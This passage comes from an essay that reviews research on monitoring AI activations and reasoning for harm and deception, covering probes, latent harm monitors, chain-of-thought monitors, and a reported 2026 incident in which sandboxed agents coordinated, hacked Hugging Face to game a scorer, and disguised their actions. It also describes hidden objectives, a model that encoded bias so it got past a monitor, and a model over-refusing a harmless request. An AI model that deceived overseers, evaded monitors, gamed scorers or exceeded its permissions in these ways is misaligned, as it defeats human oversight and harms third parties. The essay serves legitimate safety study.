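In all these experiments, the task itself makes the outcome obvious. In 2025, Marks and colleagues came closer to a real safety inspection by training a language model to pursue an objective and conceal it. They taught the model that reward models, the systems that score answers during training, supposedly have a fixed set of biases, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate and answers that recommend bottled water. The model tried to satisfy these biases and hid this from users. Marks and colleagues then tested whether teams of auditors could discover the objective, either from the model's behaviour alone or with access to its internals.

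Gurnee and colleagues later applied their lens to the same model. They asked it ordinary questions, such as what 17 times 23 is or how to make banana bread, and looked at the lens's top 25 words just as the model began its answer. In the middle layers, "reward" and "bias" appeared consistently, even when the question was unrelated to either. Neither word ever appeared in a version of the model without the hidden objective. An older, simpler lens did not detect either word, even in the model with the objective.

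This is encouraging because the aim was present before the model had done anything suspicious. But the researchers knew the objective and counted two words that fit it. Someone who didn't know it would have had to pick out "reward" and "bias" from many more ordinary words, such as "assistant", "chat" and "prompt". A monitor for harm concepts might also have ignored "reward", since it is hardly a harmful idea.

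The model had also learned its objective as a belief about reward models, which may be why words for it appeared so readily inside the network. If training had only rewarded chocolate in thousands of recipes, the model might have learned to add chocolate without representing any reason for it. The researchers also read these words without removing them to see whether the chocolate would disappear from the banana bread, though they had removed or exchanged words in other experiments. The result therefore shows that the model represented its objective, but is weaker evidence that this representation caused its behaviour.

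### Longer tasks and written plans

The experiments don't show whether a network carrying out a long plan would represent the final outcome all along or only the next stage. Keeping a village's well empty for a whole summer, for example, would take thousands of decisions. The experiments used much shorter tasks. A couplet ends after a few more words, a chess puzzle ends after a few moves, and a Sokoban level ends when the boxes are in place.

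An AI that works for that long would probably have to write things down. Gurnee and colleagues gave their model lists of unrelated words, and the lens could find only about six of the words read so far at any one time, and only one or two in a single layer. The model also had trouble with multi-step arithmetic while it was holding another concept in mind. These are limits on what the lens can find, and the model may store more in other forms. Still, it seems unlikely that a model could keep a hundred-step plan entirely in its activations. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the strongest word directions, the model's performance on school maths problems fell much less if it wrote out its working than if it had to answer immediately. They think the model could put on the page what it would otherwise have had to keep in its activations.

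Written plans should therefore help an inspector identify the AI's steps more than its aim, because even a long plan can have a short aim. The factory's AI might need pages of notes to remember which pumps to run on which nights, but "keep W7 at zero" would fit among the few things it can represent at once. Its notes could then be an ordinary pumping timetable that never mentions the aim.

The reasons a model writes down may also be wrong. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, and it described carrying the one. Internally, it had estimated the rough size of the sum and worked out the last digit separately, then combined the two. That was presumably an innocent mistake, but Maar and colleagues cite other experiments in which researchers nudged models towards a wrong answer and the models often wrote reasoning that justified it. In such cases, the answer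 seems to come first and shape the reasoning, so the text conceals why the model gave that answer.

A long task gives an inspector more chances to detect the AI's aim. If the AI has to consult its aim every time it revises the timetable, the aim should be active repeatedly, as "reward" was at the start of answer after answer. The inspector would need help to find it, because the top 25 words at each of 100,000 tokens come to 2.5 million words for a single layer. Gurnee and colleagues have begun to experiment with an automated system for such searches.

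She could also edit the notes, which takes no special tools. If she deleted the Thursday pumping from the timetable and the AI added it to Friday, she would know that something in the AI was maintaining the total amount of pumping. To learn whether the AI was doing this to empty the well or to lower the electricity bill, she would still have to check whether it pumped harder when the water at W7 rose.

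## Which internal signals are active when models do harm

Writing couplets and pushing boxes are harmless tasks, so experiments on them can't show whether a model that does something wrong represents it as wrong. To find out, researchers need to read a model's activations while it misbehaves. Most of this work is about deception, because lies are easy to produce in a laboratory and a capable deceiver might be hard to distinguish from an honest model by behaviour alone.

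### Probes for deception

Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (*Caught in the Act*, 2025) trained linear probes to tell deceptive arguments from honest ones in models that answered factual questions. The probes did no better than chance in models with 1.5 billion parameters. They were right 70–80% of the time in models with more than 7 billion parameters, and more than 90% of the time in versions of those models trained for reasoning.

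The researchers then removed the direction a probe had found, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated the process. They found about 20 directions that carried information about deception in one model and nearly 100 in two others. A monitor that reads only one of these directions could miss activity in the rest. The directions also probably don't all represent deception. Like the probe that seemed to find dog heads, a probe for deception might rely on things that tend to accompany a false argument, such as an unusual choice of evidence.

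*Caught in the Act* therefore leaves open whether the models use the signals the probes detect. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) tests this on the reasoning model QwQ-32B. Adding a probe's direction to the activations at every token substantially increased or decreased how often the model gave dishonest answers. As in the Sokoban experiment, changing the signal changed the behaviour. The probes also separated dishonest answers from honest ones in a version of the model that had no explicit instruction to deceive.

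In *Rift* (2026), small models played a bluffing game in which the model knew the answer and won by making a user believe something false, which it had to invent itself. Qwen-7B lied on 24 of 35 facts and Phi-3 on 11. The researchers compared each lie with the same model's truthful answer when it was helping a teammate with the same fact. Residual rank, a number computed from the model's activations, was higher for every lie than for the matching truthful answer. If residual rank were unrelated to lying, it would be higher for all 11 of Phi-3's lies only about once in 2,000 tries. Telling the model to act naturally and avoid suspicion didn't make its lies any harder to detect.

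A monitor in ordinary use has no truthful version of each answer to compare it with, so it may miss single lies even if detection in pairs was perfect. The game also gave the model deception as its goal, so we would expect its activations to reflect that. We can infer little from the result about a model that misleads someone while pursuing another goal.

### High scores and missed cases

*AgentDecept* (2026) tests probes on agents that use tools under pressure. Its probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979, which means it would score a randomly chosen falsified run above a randomly chosen honest one 97.9% of the time. A monitor, however, needs a threshold above which it raises an alarm. With the threshold set so that 2% of neutral turns caused a false alarm, the probe caught 56.8% of the falsified runs. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, it caught 18.9%. A combined detector for falsification,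 concealment and equivocation caught 35.9% at the 2% setting.

Given these numbers, the absence of a flag from the probe may be only weak evidence that a run involves no falsification. Suppose one run in 100 involves falsification and the false-alarm rates apply to whole runs. If the probe doesn't flag a run, the chance that the run involves falsification falls from 1% to about 0.4% at the looser threshold, but only to about 0.8% at the stricter one.

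Another limitation is that the researchers replayed Gemini's runs through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed that model's activations. Those activations may reflect signs of lying in the text that an attentive human reader would also notice. Probing a second model this way could be a practical way to monitor a closed model, but it provides no evidence about what was active in Gemini during a lie.

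### Examples that nobody can label

A detection rate is reliable only if the test examples have correct labels. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers don't yet have the examples they need to evaluate detectors of strategic deception, in which an AI systematically tries to cause a false belief to achieve something. Labelling an example as strategic requires knowing the model's beliefs and goals, which are much of what the detector is supposed to reveal.

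It can be difficult to distinguish a strategy from a habit. A dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, and then plays in the garden, may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may have learned that whining opens the door. Smith and colleagues suggest checking whether the dog keeps whining when its owner is clearly sceptical, which would point to a habit.

Smith and colleagues apply this to a model that another group trained to summarise loan applications. A second copy of the model read each summary and decided on the loan. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured backgrounds more critically, which got the information past the monitor. It may have planned this, or it may just have acquired a reflex to write critically about some people.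 Smith and colleagues guess it was a reflex, because the training was so narrow, but they say only further investigation could settle it.

If they are right, training selected the behaviour for its results, and the model may not represent any intention to discriminate or to hide anything. A deception detector that found no deception would then be correct, even though the applicants would still be worse off.

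Role-play causes a second difficulty. AI assistants have usually been reluctant to deceive, so many researchers, including Goldowsky-Dill and others in 2025, have put models in fictional scenarios that encourage deception. Smith and colleagues think it is unclear whether a model in such a scenario is deceiving anyone or just playing a deceptive character. The same doubt seems to apply to the bluffing game in *Rift*.

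Prompts can also change what a model believes, so a model that contradicts an answer it gave elsewhere may not be lying. If it isn't, the researchers would be labelling an honest answer as a lie.

Smith and colleagues discuss five ways around these problems and consider none of them sufficient alone. For example, researchers could look for statements that the model believes to be false, whatever its motive, or train a model to be deceptive and study that. Both still require them to establish what the model believes. A more promising approach is to vary a model's circumstances slightly, such as the evidence it has about its audience, and see whether its behaviour changes as it would if the model were deceiving strategically. Until researchers have examples that pass such tests, they cannot tell how often a detector misses strategic deception, even if it performs almost perfectly on simpler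 lies.

### Judging harm and planning to refuse

Harm detectors have a related problem, because the signal they read may not be about harm. A latent harm monitor reads a model's activations and classifies the user's request as harmful or harmless. Its purpose is to catch harmful requests even when the model is about to comply. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, describe such a monitor's score for a request *x* as a mixture:

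s(x) = a·J(x) + b·P(x) + ε

*J* is the model's judgement of how harmful the request is, *P* is its plan to refuse, and ε is the remainder. If *b* is large, the monitor mostly detects whether the model is going to refuse. It can look accurate because well-trained models refuse many harmful requests, but it fails when the model is going to comply with a harmful request.

To separate the two, Mishra and colleagues used the fact that models disagree about what to refuse. Take all the requests that either model A or model B refused, but not both. Let π_AB be the probability that A's monitor scores a request that A refused above one that A answered, and let π_BA be the same for B. The measure is

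Π = π_AB + π_BA − 1

Suppose the two monitors respond only to the wording and so give identical scores. If A's monitor matches A's refusals 70% of the time, B's monitor can match B's refusals only 30% of the time, because A refused exactly what B answered. Π is then 0. If each monitor instead matches its own model's refusals 70% of the time, Π is 0.4.

They tested 15 open models and 38 ways of reading the activations. One of these methods was Latent Guard, an existing monitor, which they applied at the end of the user's request and at the last token before the model's reply. They measured detection on requests reworded to be misleading, such as harmful requests with a persuasive justification and harmless ones with alarming words. They allowed each method as many false alarms as the model's own refusals produced.

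| Signal | Π (on a separate set of requests) | Harmful requests caught |
|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard at the end of the request | 0.04 | 23% |
| Latent Guard just before the reply | 0.23 | 44% |
| The model's own refusals | – | 32% |

When Latent Guard is applied at the end of the request, its score is nearly independent of what the model will do, but it catches fewer harmful requests than the model's refusals do. Even a simple classifier based only on which words appear ranked the requests better. When Latent Guard is applied just before the reply, it catches more, but largely because its score reflects the model's decision about whether to refuse. Of the 38 methods, every one that clearly beat the refusals also tracked this decision.

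Part of the improvement came from how the researchers counted refusals. They searched each reply for standard phrases, which misses refusals that are worded differently. In an audit of 135 replies that this method had counted as answers to harmful requests, only 13 gave harmful help.

Harmful requests that both the model and its monitors miss matter more for safety. Three models that Mishra and colleagues examined closely each answered between 366 and 568 of 750 persuasively worded harmful requests without Latent Guard (at either point) or a separate safety classifier flagging them. One such request was for an explanation of how people create fake invoices, supposedly to help prevent fraud. Latent Guard also flagged some harmless requests that the model wrongly refused. When someone asked for synonyms for "happy" to "murder" in an essay, Gemma-3-12B refused, and Latent Guard flagged the request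 just before the refusal.

A model's activations at the end of a request contain some information about harm that a classifier without access to the model misses. In all 15 models, a linear probe trained on these activations from 2,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless examples handled persuasive wording better than such a classifier trained on the same examples. But on the full mixed set of requests, the probe did no better than the models' own refusals.

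Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, are more optimistic. They fit a harm direction in each layer and follow a prompt's reading from the first layer to the last. For harmful prompts the reading tends to rise steadily, while for harmless ones it stays flat or fluctuates. A small classifier that uses the shape of this curve scored 98.4 on a set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. The best of four separate safety classifiers scored 96.9. (The measure, F1, combines missed cases and false alarms, and its maximum is 100.)

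The rising curve is evidence that something related to harm often becomes active even when a prompt hides its purpose. But a detection score can't distinguish a judgement of harm from a growing plan to refuse. Mohammad and Bayazıt took their readings at the last token of the prompt. In Mishra and colleagues' experiments, the exact position, before or after the tokens that open the reply, made a large difference.

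Both papers are about requests from users. When a model does harm without being asked, there may be no harmful request for it to refuse. A monitor that relies on detecting a plan to refuse would then miss the harm, even if the model internally represented exactly what it was doing.

### What written reasoning adds

Many models now write out their reasoning before they act, so a monitor can read this text as well as the activations. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 52 malicious tasks on isolated computers and used other language models to judge what the agents did. Some monitors received only the agent's commands, while others also received the task and the agent's reasoning.

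In one task, the agent had to overheat a processor until the computer shut down. It installed a stress-testing program, put the processor under full load, and switched the machine off. The monitor given only the commands flagged them because a forced shutdown could damage the system or lose data. The monitor that was also given the agent's reasoning classified the same commands as a legitimate stress test and did not flag them.

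Tian and colleagues call this failure rare. They tested four monitors on nine agents, and in 31 of the 36 combinations the monitor caught more when it could read the agent's reasoning. In another task, an agent copied photographs into a folder so that somebody could steal them later. The commands looked like a backup, but the agent's reasoning included the word "stealthily", and the monitor that read it flagged the task. Since all the tasks were malicious, these rates don't show how often the monitors would flag harmless tasks, and a monitor that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

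Whether overheating a processor is harmful depends on the context. An engineer might type the same commands to test a new machine. The monitor's error was about whose computer it was and what the owner wanted, and the commands don't include that information. The experiment doesn't show whether a concept of harm was active in the agent, because the monitors read only text.

In *HarmThoughts*, Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied what models write while they go along with harmful requests. They collected 1,018 pieces of reasoning from four models, containing 56,931 sentences. People labelled the first 691 sentences, and a language model labelled the rest using those as examples. In total, 68.9% of the sentences were labelled harmful, 8.5% safety-preserving and 22.6% neutral.

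Kakkar and colleagues labelled each sentence by what it contributed to the outcome, so we can't conclude that a harm concept was active in 68.9% of the sentences. Their harmful categories include breaking a task into steps and finding a way round an obstacle, which are the kinds of innocuous steps in Soares's argument. The label also depends on what the model does next. For example, "This activity is illegal and could result in prosecution" counts as genuine caution if the model then refuses, but as an empty disclaimer if it then helps.

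A monitor that reads one sentence as the model writes it has no access to what comes next. Probes and language-model judges both did much worse when Kakkar and colleagues tested them on these finer distinctions, although extra training helped considerably. Too little training therefore explains part of the problem, but a monitor that has to act before the outcome is clear will always lack some of the information the labels depend on.

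### The Hugging Face incident

Researchers designed all these experiments to produce misconduct, but in July 2026 AI agents misbehaved without anyone asking them to. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

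Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined what the agents had written. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. Many of the agents had tasks that an error had made impossible, and they looked for a way to get the automated scorer to pass their work anyway. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had found each answer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

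OpenAI had first reported a different aim, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. It said the agents wanted to steal solutions to the test. The two aims would lead to much the same actions, and only a long look at the agents' messages and reasoning revealed the difference. In both accounts, the agents attacked Hugging Face to get information rather than to hurt the company, so a monitor that looked only for harmful aims could have found none.

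Wijk and colleagues report that the agents nevertheless "realized this activity was out of scope and unethical". Of the 533 agents active on the message board at the height of the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in. They joined because they thought the research would be useful to the whole group and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. At least one agent decided not to take part. A reader's comment on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* points to this agent, which, in its paraphrased reasoning, called the activity malicious.

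The incident therefore resembles variant C of the river example, in which the AI knows that its plan is harmful and goes ahead. But "out of scope" is about permission and "unethical" is a general verdict, so neither refers to a victim or to any particular damage. A monitor with features only for deception, injury and sabotage might also have needed a feature for acting without permission.

The agents' private vocabulary could also have confused a monitor. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had already seen its answer in a way that might lead the scorer to disqualify it. A search for alarming words would have flagged "poisoned", although the term had nothing to do with poison. An ordinary-looking message about how the scorer checked transcripts, however, could be part of a plan to fool the scorer.

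In all the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, when agents thought about altering their transcripts, they were thinking about deceiving the scorer rather than people. About 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated contained actions that an agent had successfully disguised as something else. The agents didn't seem interested in disguising their reasoning, so in this incident their written thoughts may have been more trustworthy than the record of their actions.

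Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts with reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files. They left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable, because there was so much material. Their evidence is also all text. It shows that some agents wrote that the attack was wrong, but not whether any harm feature was active in the network, or what was active in agents that joined without writing about ethics.

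*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports OpenAI's view that its system for monitoring reasoning would probably have caught the agents if it had been running. That seems plausible, given what the agents wrote. But the safeguard works only while models reason in readable text. OpenAI acknowledged "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" in the system card for GPT-6 Astra, the safety report it published with the model in September 2026. Davies and Bearman add that Anthropic has raised similar concerns, particularly about its Mythos-class models, and that Google DeepMind finds Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than earlier models, though its reasoning is still legible. As models write down less of their reasoning, inspectors have to rely more on the models' activations.

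### Three readings of a silent detector

Suppose a model does some harm and a harm detector that reads its activations stays silent. There are three possible explanations:

- **The model did not foresee the harm.** In variant A of the river example, the AI's model of the river ends at the factory, so a better detector would not have helped.
- **The model foresaw the outcome, but no harm concept was active.** In variant B, the AI predicts that W7 will be empty but doesn't know that W7 is a village well. The detector was right about harm concepts.
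- **The detector missed an active harm concept.** In variant C, the AI knows that 100 households will go without water. The detector may have had too strict a threshold, or read one direction when the concept was in another, or tracked the model's plan to refuse and not its judgement.

The remedy depends on which explanation is right. It could be an independent prediction of the plan's consequences, a way to read the model's own forecasts, or a better detector.

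Only the explanation in which the model foresaw the outcome with no harm concept active fully supports Soares's argument. An AI that causes harm by accident isn't working around forbidden thoughts, and if a harm concept was active but went undetected, that supports the opposite side.

The falsification probe in *AgentDecept* missed 43% of falsified runs even at its looser threshold, so a detector could plausibly miss a harm concept that is present. But an inspector can't just assume this whenever a detector finds nothing. Any counterexample to the claim that harmful plans involve harm concepts could then be blamed on the detector, which would make the claim impossible to refute.

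### An experiment to tell them apart

A suitable experiment would keep a model's actions the same and vary what it knows about their consequences. Researchers could build a simulated factory and river in which the cheapest pumping schedule always empties W7. They would then run the same AI under several conditions:

1. The AI has no information about anything downstream.
2. The AI knows how pumping affects W7, but not what W7 is.
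3. The AI also knows that W7 is a village's only well.
4. The AI knows instead that W7 is a disused gauge in an empty valley.

The AI's score would depend only on the factory's costs, so that it had a reason to choose the same schedule each time. If it chose a different schedule when it knew about the village, that would be interesting, but the researchers would have to exclude those runs from the comparison. The disused-gauge condition is needed because a detector might respond to any extra detail about W7, not just to harm.

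Under each condition, the researchers would look for a prediction of the water level and change it, as Bush and colleagues changed the planned routes in Sokoban. To test whether the prediction influences the plan, they could add a charge for low water, like the one in variant B. If the AI uses its prediction, it should then pump less when they make it expect a lower level.

These conditions would provide a set of known cases. The researchers could then examine a run in which they didn't know why the detector had been silent:

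| Explanation | Can they find a prediction for W7 that affects the plan? | What happens if they tell the AI that W7 is a village well? |
|---|---|---|
| The AI did not foresee the harm | No | The detector stays silent, unless the AI can now work out what pumping does to the well |
| The AI foresaw the outcome, but no harm concept was active | Yes | The detector responds |
| The detector missed an active harm concept | Yes | The detector stays silent, because the AI already knew |

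The test could miss a prediction that the AI holds in a form the researchers' tools can't read. They could check for this by asking the AI to bring W7 to various levels, but success would show only that the AI could have foreseen the result, not that it did.

The detector might also not fire after the researchers mention the village because the AI represents the facts without activating a concept of harm. Perhaps it represents 100 households without water as a plain fact, like the price of electricity. To investigate, the researchers could replace the AI's representation of the village with one of an empty valley, much as Gurnee and colleagues replaced "spider" with "ant", and see what else changes. If the AI had been wording its notices to the village council more carefully than its other letters, and stopped after the replacement, its representation of the village had been influencing what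 it wrote. The researchers would then have to decide whether that representation amounted to a concept of harm or only to facts from which a person would infer harm.

Researchers have already done parts of this. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* changes a deception signal and observes the effect, Mishra and colleagues separate a judgement of harm from a decision, and Smith and colleagues recommend varying what a model believes. None of them holds a harmful action fixed while varying whether the model foresees the result and whether it knows the result is harmful.

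Researchers could start with the Hugging Face transcripts, without building a simulation. The transcripts include moments when agents wrote that the attack was out of scope or unethical, so researchers know roughly when a good detector should respond. OpenAI, which has the models, could replay the transcripts through them and read the activations just before those moments. It could then look for the same signals in agents that joined the attack without writing about whether they should. If the signals were present, those agents had probably recognised the problem without writing it down. If they were absent, researchers would still have to find out whether the agents had considered how the attack would affect Hugging Face.
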